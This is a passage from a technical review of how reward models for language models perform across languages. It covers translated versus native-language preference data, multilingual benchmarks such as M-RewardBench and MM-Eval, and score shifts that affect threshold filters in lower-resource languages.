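The translated tests may exaggerate these losses. All twelve models trained on translated data scored 6 to 15 points higher on the English test than on the test in their training language. The Llama model trained on Chinese, for example, scored 81.0% in English and 65.6% in Chinese. Either the base models' advantage in English outweighs training on 86,000 pairs in another language, or a fair number of pairs in the translated tests have no right answer, or both.

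These target languages are also fairly easy, because a base model has plenty of text to learn from. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages.

### What happens to the representations

Hong and colleagues have a different explanation for English's lead. In their view, English training preserves what the base model already knows about languages, while training in other languages damages it. To measure this, they used BeleBele, a reading test that has the same passages in many languages. They fed a reward model one passage in English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and took the final hidden state for each, the list of numbers from which the model computes its score. These five lists form the rows of a matrix. Its five singular values measure how much the rows spread out along independent directions,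 and the statistic is

share = largest singular value / sum of all five singular values

The share is 1 if all five rows point the same way, and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. For rows of equal length, the share is 0.38 when the cosine of the angle between every two rows is 0.5, and 0.63 when it is 0.9. A higher share means that the model represents the five versions of the passage more similarly.

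English-trained reward models stayed closest to the base model on this measure, while Korean-trained ones moved furthest from it, towards a higher share. Both effects were stronger in Llama, and training in the target language also hurt Llama more. Hong and colleagues conclude from this that good transfer depends on preserving the base model's representations.

A higher share could equally be a good sign. Both LeVine and colleagues and Wu and Choudhury expect transfer to work better when different languages lie close together. The share rises if the five versions of a passage move together while different passages stay apart, which should help transfer, but it also rises if all texts collapse towards one point, which would ruin transfer. The share can't distinguish these cases because it uses only one passage at a time and doesn't compare different passages. It also can't show whether the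 model still separates good answers from bad ones, because BeleBele passages aren't answers.

Accuracy is only loosely related to how far training moved the model from its base. Korean training moved Llama furthest, but Chinese training gave slightly lower accuracy. A more direct test would freeze the base model and train only the scoring layer in each language. If English still led, damage to the base model's representations could not explain its lead.

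### The opposite result on Reddit

Wu and Choudhury found that reward models did better on average when trained in the target language. They used Gemma 2B, a base model with two billion parameters, and votes from three Reddit forums, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Reward models trained on the translated votes scored about 66% on average, against 62% for those trained on the English originals. Hong and colleagues had found the opposite with their small models, where English led by about 4 points, so the two results differ by about 8 points.

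Familiar topics and voting habits can't explain why the English-trained models did worse, because both groups of models were trained on posts from the same forums as the test pairs. But only the target-trained models were trained on the target language and on the translation style of NLLB, the system that also translated the test pairs. Testing on posts written in Korean, or translated by another system, would show how much of the 4-point gap comes from familiarity with NLLB's quirks. The Chinese chat results suggest that this kind of familiarity can matter a lot.

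The content of the tests explains part of the disagreement. These Reddit forums cover legal advice, science questions and simple explanations, and contain little of the maths and code that gave English its lead on RewardBench. Without the reasoning category, that lead shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.5 for the small models and disappears for the 7B Qwen model. The base models also differ, and if Gemma 2B is weaker in Korean and Thai than Llama or Qwen, it has more to gain from training in those languages.

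Translation lowered accuracy on Reddit data even when the training and test data matched. Reward models trained and tested on the original English posts averaged about 73%, 7 points more than those trained and tested on translations. Some of that gap comes from the base model being weaker in the target languages, and the rest must come from information lost in translation. Training on the English and translated votes together gave 68%, better than training on either alone.

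### Classifier and implicit reward models on translated answers

Implicit reward models may transfer differently, because they rely more on the exact tokens in an answer. Razin and colleagues trained classifier and implicit reward models on 2,000 English pairs from UltraFeedback, using six base models with one to eight billion parameters. They tested the models on 200 other pairs and on three altered copies, in which GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The prompts stayed in English. They also trained a simple generative model, which outputs the probability of "Yes" when given a prompt and answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

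| Test answers | Classifier | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrased in English | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |

The classifier is more accurate than the implicit model in every row. Razin and colleagues describe it as the more robust of the two, which is true of its accuracy after translation, but not of how much accuracy it loses. Its accuracy falls by 10.7 points in French and 9.0 in Spanish, compared with 3.0 and 3.4 for the implicit model. Its lead shrinks from 10.6 points in English to 2.9 in French, or about six of the 200 test pairs. The generative model is less accurate than the classifier in English and slightly more accurate in French and Spanish, though the difference is too small to matter on a test of this size.

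The theory behind the experiment is easiest to see in a single training step that adjusts only a classifier's scoring layer and leaves its hidden states fixed. Training on one preference pair raises a new answer's score if that answer's hidden state is more similar to the winner's than to the loser's. The wording matters only through the hidden state, so if an English answer's score rises, its French translation's score rises too, as long as their hidden states are close.

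For an implicit model, the effect also depends on the new answer's tokens. The answer's score rises if they match the winner's but can fall if they differ, even when the meaning is the same, because raising the probability of one token lowers that of its competitors. Razin and colleagues prove, under strong simplifications (fixed hidden states and one-token answers), that an implicit model never exceeds 50% accuracy on answers whose tokens were absent from training.

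In a small experiment, researchers trained reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over answers that disagree. They then tested the models on answers with new wording, such as "My response would be certainly". Classifiers ranked all of the new answers correctly. Implicit reward models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing, so training had taught them to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

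In the larger experiment, the implicit model lost about 3 points under translation and 6.7 under paraphrase. If new tokens were the only problem, translation should have hurt it more. The theory suggests that the harmful effect is strongest for tokens that could have appeared in the same place, which is much more likely for an English synonym than for a French word. Paraphrasing may therefore push scores in the wrong direction, while translation mostly makes them uninformative.

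The errors Razin and colleagues report are mostly below one point, but they measure variation between training runs on the same 200 pairs. The choice of test pairs adds about 3 points of uncertainty to each model's accuracy. Bad paraphrases are a smaller worry, since the researchers rejected one of the 40 they checked by hand and a language model flagged 9 of all 400. They describe no such check for the translations. Judging two French answers to an English question is also odd, because a real French user would write the question in French too.

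### Larger models and data written in the target language

Translated data can't show how well a reward model handles text that people write in Korean or Spanish. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by comparing translated training data with data generated directly in the target language. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write instructions in each language, with five answers to each at different levels of quality, and trained generative reward models on this data. The labels come from the quality level Claude was asked to produce, not from human judgment.

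With three languages besides English and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, each kind of training data did better on the kind of test it resembled, much as in the Reddit and Chinese chat results. On MM-Eval, a benchmark written mostly by native speakers, training on directly generated data gave 64.8% and training on translated data gave 62.8%. On M-REWARDBENCH, which consists of translations, translated data gave 78.2% and directly generated data 76.9%. The gaps are small, and the two training sets contained different questions and answers, so the origin of the text was not the only difference between them.

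Neither training set raised accuracy on MM-Eval above the untrained base model's 66.1%. The finished model of the same size, trained on more data that included five languages besides English and examples of good and bad translations, reached 69.7%. The same training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MM-Eval from 68.2% to 77.3%. It slightly lowered accuracy on the translated benchmark, M-REWARDBENCH, from 80.8% to 79.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have concluded that the training did harm.

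Preference data from real users and human judges now exist in several languages. HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,063 pairs in 13 languages other than English, with prompts that people sent to ChatGPT and labels from fluent speakers. About 2,400 of these pairs are in Chinese, and about 800 each are in Korean, French and Spanish, far fewer than the 86,000 pairs in the translation experiments. Wang and colleagues used the dataset to train reward models with 70 billion parameters. Researchers could still train one reward model on 800 Spanish pairs and another on 800 English pairs, then test both on Spanish data that was not translated from another language.

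Even that experiment would change more than the language. The prompts in other languages date from before April 2023, while the general English ones come from a later and larger collection. A different company supplied the annotators for each group. Annotators for the other languages often rated one answer only slightly better, while those for English tended to choose "better" or "much better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the older prompts were easier, so the answers differed less in quality. If the Spanish-trained model did worse, weaker preferences in its training data could be the reason.

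## Benchmarks of existing reward models in many languages

In the experiments above, researchers trained their own reward models so that little except the language would differ. Most developers instead pick an existing reward model and want to know how well it will work in Turkish or Hindi. Multilingual benchmarks test this directly, often by translating an English test. Wrong labels in the test data are the most important kind of noise here, because translation can create them.

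### M-RewardBench and the labels that translation spoils

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. People then checked the translations and removed pairs whose prompts contained several errors or relied on features of English. They also removed some coding questions that translation software handles badly, such as those about Excel functions. Of the 2,985 original pairs, 2,869 remain in each language: 296 in Chat, 407 in Chat-Hard, 736 in Safety and 1,430 in Reasoning.

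In one of the removed prompts, the user asks for two rhymes for "moon". "Soon, Loon" is labelled as better than "Clone, June, Nore, Tune", which is right in English. In Spanish, "moon" becomes "luna" and "soon" becomes "pronto", so the preferred answer no longer rhymes and neither answer should be preferred.

Translation can also reverse which answer is right. Suppose a prompt asks whether "cat" or "dog" comes first in the alphabet, and "cat" is labeled the preferred answer. In German the answers become "Katze" and "Hund", so the rejected answer is now right. A reward model that orders the words correctly is marked right in English but wrong in German. By the formula for wrong test labels, reversals in just under 4% of pairs would lower the measured accuracy of a reward model that is right 90% of the time by 3 points. The same share of pairs left with no right answer would lower it by half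 as much.

To check whether the labels still held after translation, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between the two answers in a sample of pairs. After filtering, the speakers' agreement with the original labels rose from 80.0% to 98.0% of pairs in Spanish, from 84.1% to 94.2% in Hindi and from 86.7% to 95.3% in Indonesian. Most of the disagreements had little to do with translation. In the Safety category, speakers had often picked a helpful but harmful answer where the label favours a refusal, and the researchers settled these cases by discussing them with the speakers. The later figures are therefore not independent estimates of how many labels are right. The researchers did not run this check in the other 20 languages.

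### Losses by type of reward model and by category

Gureja and colleagues tested 23 reward models from 2024 or earlier. Generative models scored about 3 points lower on average on the translated tests than on the English ones, and at most 6 points lower. Classifier and implicit models dropped by more than 8 points on average, and the largest drop for each type was more than 13. The table shows the change in accuracy for six of the ten models that did best on the translated tests, and the average for all ten.

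| Reward model | Type | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Generative | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Generative | −1.8 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |
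| Average of the top ten | | −6.2 | −5.6 | −6.0 | −2.3 |

(The text of the paper gives the Chat-Hard loss as 5.96 points, but in its table that is the figure for Safety.)

The difference between the types comes mostly from ordinary chat, where the seven generative models in the top ten lost 1.7 points on average and the other three lost 17. Hong and colleagues' English-trained classifiers had the same weakness, with less than 60% accuracy on translated Chinese chat. On Chat-Hard, however, the generative models lost slightly more than the others.

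The average for generative models also looks better than it should because many of them had little accuracy to lose. Half of the 14 scored below 66% on the translated tests. Gemma 1.1 7B, for example, scored 58.4%, not far above guessing.

Some reward models' scores vary much more across languages than others'. GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. The classifier Tülu 2.5 13B scored 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi, where guessing would score 50%. Testing it only in Portuguese, Spanish and French would not have revealed its weakness in Hindi.

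M-RewardBench also tests whether reward models can pick the better of two translations, using 800 pairs between English and either German or Chinese. The labels come from human ratings, and the test items were not translated with Google Translate. The gap between classifier and generative reward models nearly disappears on these pairs. The classifier Eurus RM 7B scored 80.0% and the generative Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.1%, although Eurus was 8 points behind on the translated tests.

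### Does the reward model reach the same verdict in both languages?

Equal accuracy in two languages can hide different verdicts. A reward model that gets 80% of pairs right in both English and Indonesian may fail on the same pairs, in which case it always agrees with itself. It may also fail on entirely different pairs, and then its verdicts match on only 60% of them. Gureja and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance:

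κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, two unrelated sets of verdicts would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. If the actual verdicts agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

No reward model reached a perfect agreement score of 1 between its verdicts in English and its verdicts in other languages. The more accurate models were not always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B had a higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%) but changed its verdicts more often between languages. Most changes occurred in the Chat category, with fewer in Reasoning and Safety, where the right answer is clearer.

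Observed agreement doesn't depend on the test labels, so a wrong label cannot lower it. A bad translation can, because a good reward model should change its choice if the translator garbles the better answer.

### Translation quality, resource level and script

Gureja and colleagues also translated the benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker system than Google Translate, and tested ten reward models on both versions. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate. This difference is about as large as the generative models' average loss in accuracy, so better translation might remove much of that loss.

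The effect can be much larger. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language judges, which are generative reward models that compare two answers to a question about an image. They translated one English benchmark into 24 languages with three versions of Google's Gemini, keeping the images and original labels the same. The average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, was 68.8% with the best translator, 64.4% with a cheaper one and 58.1% with the cheapest. Some of the 10.7-point drop must come from translation errors that made the labels wrong, and some from text that became hard to follow even though its labels were still correct. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

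The ranking of the judges stayed the same with all three translators, and Laskar and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages reflect the judges themselves. The stable ranking supports the comparisons between judges, but it gives little evidence of the size of the gap with English, since bad translation could lower every judge's score without changing their order.

Differences between languages are just as hard to interpret. In the full results of Gureja and colleagues, average accuracy across all 23 reward models was highest in Portuguese (70.5%) and lowest in Persian (64.1%), with Hebrew and Hindi barely above Persian. (In their text, they name Arabic as the lowest, but its average in the full results is 66.1%.) They find that accuracy tends to rise with a language's resource class (class 5 has the most text and other data) and is higher for the Latin and Cyrillic scripts.

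These two explanations overlap, since many of the languages with the most data use the Latin script. Indonesian helps separate them because it uses the Latin script but has less data (class 3) than Persian and Hindi (class 4). Its average is 68.6%, about 4 points higher than theirs, so script may matter apart from the amount of data. Google Translate may also simply be better at Indonesian. None of the 23 languages is truly low-resource, so M-RewardBench doesn't measure how well reward models do in a language like Yoruba.

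### MM-Eval, a test with little translation

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-EVAL*, argue against translating whole preference datasets. Translation can introduce small errors that invalidate the labels, and a translated English test omits problems that arise only in other languages, such as an answer that drifts from Korean into English. They therefore built most of their 4,981 pairs in the target languages, or had native speakers revise the translations. The last column of the table is the average over the 12 reward models and judges they tested.

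| Subset | Preferred and rejected answers | Pairs | Languages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Right and wrong solutions to school maths problems, written by a language model in the target language | 1,970 | 11 | 72.1% |
| Chat | Higher- and lower-ranked replies in conversations written by volunteers | 444 | 7 | 69.6% |
| Linguistics | Right and wrong answers about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order | 450 | 6 | 74.1% |
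| Language hallucination | A clean answer and a copy with words from other languages mixed in | 1,203 | 7 | 76.0% |
| Safety | A refusal and a harmful answer to a harmful request | 914 | 10 | 41.9% |

The Linguistics subset contains questions that translation would make invalid. Specialists compiled the word lists separately for each language, so the answer to the German alphabet question is based on German words. A sixth subset compares raw scores across 122 languages.

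Son and colleagues give the overall average as 68.9%, though the totals in their results table average 66.7%. The safety subset lowers the average. Eight of the 12 models scored below 50% on it, meaning they preferred the harmful answer more often than not. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the refusal in only 7.8% of pairs. Language is mostly not the cause, because the model scored just 6.5% in English. The requests come from a collection designed to trick safety filters, and many of the judges evidently rewarded answers for being helpful. The subset also relies most on Google Translate, which supplied the requests and the harmful answers but not the refusals. The refusals are therefore more fluent, which should have made the test easier.

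Results within the Safety subset still vary by language, and resource level does not fully explain the variation. Son and colleagues class Galician, Swahili and Basque as low-resource, but the results for Galician are much closer to the English results than those for Swahili and Basque are.

| Reward model | English | Galician | Swahili | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (classifier) | 91.3% | 86.5% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
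| Prometheus 2 8x7B (generative) | 89.3% | 73.1% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4 (generative) | 51.6% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 33.3% |

Each figure is based on about 90 pairs and could be off by 10 points in either direction, but the pattern is the same in all three models. Galician closely resembles Portuguese and Spanish, so a model trained on a lot of text in those languages can probably process it, while Basque has no close relatives.

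When a test is built separately in each language, the pairs differ between languages, which makes scores harder to compare. In Reasoning, accuracy was often higher in low-resource languages. GPT-4o, for example, scored 89.6% in Telugu and 78.3% in English. Son and colleagues explain that the model that wrote the solutions makes subtle mistakes in English but obvious ones in Telugu. M-RewardBench has translation errors, but it uses the same questions in every language. A developer has to choose between a fair comparison of languages and labels that are more likely to be right.

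### Which benchmarks predict useful reward models?

One way to judge a benchmark is to check whether reward models that score well on it also do well in use. Son and colleagues had a small language model write 32 answers to each question in a multilingual set of competition maths problems, and five reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters each picked the best answer. Scores on MM-Eval explained 85% of the variation in the quality of these picks (p = 0.03), while scores on RewardBench and M-RewardBench explained almost none of it.

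This is encouraging for MM-Eval, but the correlation of 0.92 comes from only five reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Translation can't be the only reason the other benchmarks failed, because RewardBench is in its original English and failed too.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts on ten cultures, each with its own language. The prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Strong language models wrote the good answers using correct reference material. Language models also wrote the bad answers, but from material that didn't match the culture in question.

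They then used 20 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on three other tests of cultural knowledge, and trained policies with 17 reward models. CARB scores predicted both outcomes well. In the training experiment, they explained more than 60% of the variation, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%. Both experiments used many more than five reward models. But a test of cultural knowledge should predict cultural knowledge better than a test made up largely of maths, code and refusals, whether or not the second test was translated. The results show that M-RewardBench is a poor guide to cultural tasks, but not how much of that is due to translation.

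Reward models can rank differently on M-RewardBench and CARB. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, the classifier INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 90.4% and GPT-4o scored 80.3%. On CARB in the same languages, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, with 72.3% against 70.7% for INF-ORM.

CARB's questions differ between cultures, so a lower score in Arabic than in German may only mean that the Arabic questions are harder. Comparing two reward models within each language avoids this problem. INF-ORM, a classifier, beat the generative Qwen3-235B by 6 points in English (77.5% against 71.5%) but lost to it by 14 points in Vietnamese and 11 in Thai. Question difficulty can't easily explain why the classifier's strength is concentrated in English.

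Zhang, Chen and colleagues also edited answers to test what affects the scores. In some answers they changed the cultural fact, which should change the score. In others they only rephrased or translated the text, or removed the name of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed mainly when the fact changed. Weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so a high score from them may reflect a familiar phrase or language.

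### Has the gap with English narrowed?

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on translated tests. *mR3* compares generative models from 2025 in English and in M-RewardBench's 23 languages. In the table, R3 and mR3 are both Qwen3-14B trained further as reward models, R3 on English data only and mR3 on data in 72 languages.

| Reward model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
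| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 84.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 76.3% |

The gap between the first two columns ranges from 0.6 to 3.5 points. GPT-4 Turbo already had a small gap in 2024, losing an average of 1.9 points across the four categories. But Gemma 2 9B, the open model with the highest accuracy on the translated tests that year, lost 3.1 points by the same measure, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B lost 6.2. Qwen3-14B now loses little more than 1. Gaps this small are hard to measure. M-RewardBench leaves out 116 of the English pairs, which alone could shift the gap by half a point or more if they are unusually hard or easy.

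Classifiers have improved even more. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) measured 88.2% on M-RewardBench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose preference data are all in English. URM, the best classifier in the 2024 survey, is about the same size and scored 76.2%. *CROCO* gives no English score for the Skywork model, so the model's gap with English is unknown, but the paper's figures allow a comparison between languages. The six West European languages in the table are Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

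| Reward model | Type | Six West European languages | Other 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Classifier | 74.4% | 64.3% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 90.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Generative | 91.3% | 90.6% |

The new Skywork model is 12 points better than URM in both groups of languages, so the gap between the groups is no smaller than with URM. However, the gap is much smaller than with Tülu 2.5, and it almost disappears with Qwen3.6, a generative model from 2026.

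The benchmark for vision-language judges adds Bengali and Kazakh to the languages of M-RewardBench. GPT-5 scored almost as well in Kazakh (80.6%) as in English (81.7%). Most of the other judges did worst in Kazakh. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open judge, scored 69.6% in English, 62.0% in Kazakh, and between 66% and 71% in the other languages.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the weakest commercial model Laskar and colleagues tested, judged these pairs about as badly in English (40.2%) as it did on average across languages (40.8%). It therefore doesn't fit their warning that some cheaper models do well in English but much worse in other languages.

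Accuracy also doesn't show whether a generative judge, which sees both answers at once, tends to favour the first or the second. Classifiers score each answer separately, so the order can't affect them. Laskar and colleagues showed generative judges every pair in both orders and compared the accuracies. For the InternVL-3.5 models, the two accuracies differed by 15.8 points in English and by an average of 31.2 points in other languages. The difference was also larger outside English for Gemma 3 (10.0 points, up from 5.1) and Qwen3-VL (14.4, up from 11.0).

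For the strongest generative models, the gap with English has nearly closed on translated tests in well-resourced languages, and for GPT-5 it has nearly closed in Kazakh too. Open models still lag in Kazakh, and the low scores for Swahili and Basque come from 2024 models. A small gap on translated tests does not guarantee good judgement on text that was not translated. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B does as well as GPT-OSS-120B on M-RewardBench but scores almost 9 points lower on MM-Eval. On IndoPref, which tests preferences in Indonesian, no model in the *mR3* comparison exceeded 74.1%, though disagreement between annotators may keep any model from scoring much higher.

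### Differences that a survey cannot separate

Developers can use these surveys to choose a reward model, but the surveys rarely show why one model is better than another. Skywork-Reward-V2 and URM differ in both base model and preference data, so either could explain the 12-point improvement. The 2024 comparison of model types has the same problem, because most of the generative models were general-purpose chatbots, some very large, while the classifiers had 7 to 13 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues, who kept the base models and data the same, found almost no difference between classifiers and generative models on French and Spanish answers. The large advantage of generative models in the 2024 comparison may therefore come more from their size and multilingual training than from the way they judge answers.

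Comparing models that share a base is more informative. R3 and mR3 both start from Qwen3-14B. Training R3 only in English raised accuracy in English by 1.3 points and lowered it slightly on M-RewardBench and MM-Eval. Training mR3 in 72 languages raised accuracy by 1.1 points in English, 0.7 on M-RewardBench and 1.7 on MM-Eval. However, mR3 also had 100,000 training examples while R3 had only about 4,000, so the difference in results may not come from language alone.

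The two versions of Nemotron-49B are closer in number of examples, with 22,400 for the English one and 40,500 for the multilingual one. The multilingual version scored 0.8 points higher on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval but 1.2 points lower on IndoPref.

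## Raw scores that differ between languages

Pairwise accuracy compares answers to the same prompt in the same language. Many developers also use the score itself, for example to block every answer below a fixed cut-off. They then need a score of 2.0 to mean the same in Thai as in English. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still not meet this requirement.

### A shift that pairwise accuracy misses

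Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the rice pair and its Thai translation:

| Answer | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| B ("freezing makes rice poisonous") | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100% in each language. The score gap is 1.5 in both languages, so the model has the same confidence (82%) and the same calibration error in both. But a filter with a cut-off of 1.0 blocks the false answer in English and lets it through in Thai.

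Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so training does not prevent such a shift unless some pairs mix the two languages. But this does not explain why Thai scores higher rather than lower. If the arbitrary zero point were the whole explanation, different reward models should favour different languages.

### Higher scores for languages with less text

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that the shifts mostly go in the same direction. They tested four generative judges, prompted to score answers from 1 to 5, and four classifier reward models on RewardBench and its translations, in 23 languages in total. They compared raw scores only on rejected answers, 100 per language in each of the four categories, because good answers cluster at the top of the scale.

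The table shows average scores for nine of the languages. The classifiers' scores are in standardised units, since each model has its own scale.

| Language | Generative judges (1–5) | Classifiers (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | +0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
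| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Zhou and colleagues measured resource level by a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the classifiers, the Spearman correlation between resource level and score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the ranking by score was exactly the reverse of the ranking by amount of text. The relationship was weaker for the generative judges. These judges also read their marking instructions in the language of the answer, so the Hindi instructions may have led to higher marks than the English ones.

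The eight models agree more about which languages score highest and lowest than about the order of those in between. The language averages of the two classifiers built on Llama correlate at 0.59, but those of some other pairs of models barely correlate. There are also exceptions at the extremes, such as the classifier Skywork-Gemma giving English the highest average of all 23 languages in the Reasoning category.

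### Acceptance rates under one threshold

To see how the shifts would affect a filter, Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for each model and category, at the median score, and measured the share of answers above it in each language. For the classifiers, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares averaged 33 percentage points and reached 43 in Chat-Hard. The 43-point figure appears to be an average over the four classifiers, not the maximum they present it as, because one of their examples exceeds it. On Safety, Skywork-Llama-8B accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian, a gap of 44 points. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

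In one prompt from that category, the user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The preferred answer challenges the premise and the rejected answer accepts it. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but the rejected answer scored −4.51 in English, below the shared threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

Gaps this wide can arise even when language has only a small influence on individual scores. In the regressions that Zhou and colleagues report, language alone explains about 4% of the variation in scores on average, which means the standard deviation of the language effects is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. Across 23 languages, the highest and lowest language averages would then typically differ by about 0.8 standard deviations of the scores. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is set at the median, those two languages would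 have acceptance rates of about 66% and 34%, a gap close to the average one they found.

Setting the threshold at the median score of the rejected answers is unusual, however, because it lets half of the bad answers through. With the same shift and a threshold that accepts 5% of bad answers in a typical language, the rates would be about 11% and 2%. The gap is only 9 points, but a bad answer is still about five times as likely to get through in one language as in the other.

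Pairwise accuracy cannot detect a uniform shift in scores, but in these data the shift often comes with a loss of accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the classifier URM ranks 97% of Chat pairs correctly in English but only 56% in Hebrew, although they describe accuracy as uniformly high.

They then tested two newer judges, including one that reasons before it answers, and found the same pattern. They call these frontier models, but neither was at the frontier by 2026, and Qwen3-32B has fewer than half the parameters of the Qwen 2.5 72B judge in the first group.

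| Judge | Category | Highest minus lowest language average (1–5 scale) | Correlation with resource level | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Chat-Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | Chat-Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 points |

### How the test data were translated

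Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench using Google Translate and had people filter the results. They list human-written translations among the things they did not test. Zhou and colleagues mistakenly write that professionals translated the whole benchmark and that it contains no machine translation.

The mistake matters because the finding depends on the content being the same in every language. Wrong training labels do not affect this comparison, and wrong test labels have little effect, since the label is used only to pick out the rejected answer. The text itself may be noisy, because the English answers are originals and all the others are machine translations. English may therefore score lowest partly because its answers were not translated.

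Machine translation could also cause some of the differences among the other 22 languages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, asked GPT-4o to choose between a text written by a person and the same text after machine translation into another language and back. They used ten languages at each of three resource levels, with 200 texts per language. GPT-4o's preference for the machine-translated version was small in high-resource languages and much stronger in low-resource ones. If reward models share this preference, translated answers would gain most in low-resource languages, which is the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. But GPT-4o compared two versions in the same language, and nobody has shown that classifiers' raw scores respond in the same way. One could test this directly by translating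 the English answers into Hindi and back, then comparing their scores with those of the originals.

### The Language Consistency Index

The part of MM-Eval that compares raw scores avoids this problem because it uses reading tests that people translated into 122 languages. Son and colleagues used 50 tests per language. The prompt asks for an example of a reading test. The good answer is a real test, with a passage, a question and four choices. The bad answer mixes parts of different tests that don't fit together. The same parts are mixed in every language.

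For each language, they subtract the average score of the bad answers from that of the good ones. The Language Consistency Index divides each language's gap by the largest gap in any language and averages the results:

index = average over languages of (gap in this language / largest gap)

An index of 1 means that the gap is the same in every language. Proprietary judges scored near or above 0.8, while open judges and classifiers rarely scored above 0.6. The index cannot detect a uniform shift, because adding the same amount to every Thai score leaves the Thai gap unchanged. The rice example would get a 1 even though the false Thai answer passes the filter.

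Son and colleagues also found that, in the scores behind the index, good answers scored lower and bad answers scored higher as the amount of text in a language fell. Prometheus 2 8x7B, an open judge, made errors in both directions in its written judgements. It gave one good test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it described a question about battery life that the test did not contain. It gave one scrambled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised the clear link between passage and question.

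### Can the gap shrink while scores rise?

At first sight this conflicts with the finding that lower-resource languages get higher scores. An example with invented scores shows how both could hold:

| | English | Lower-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Bad answer | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.25 |

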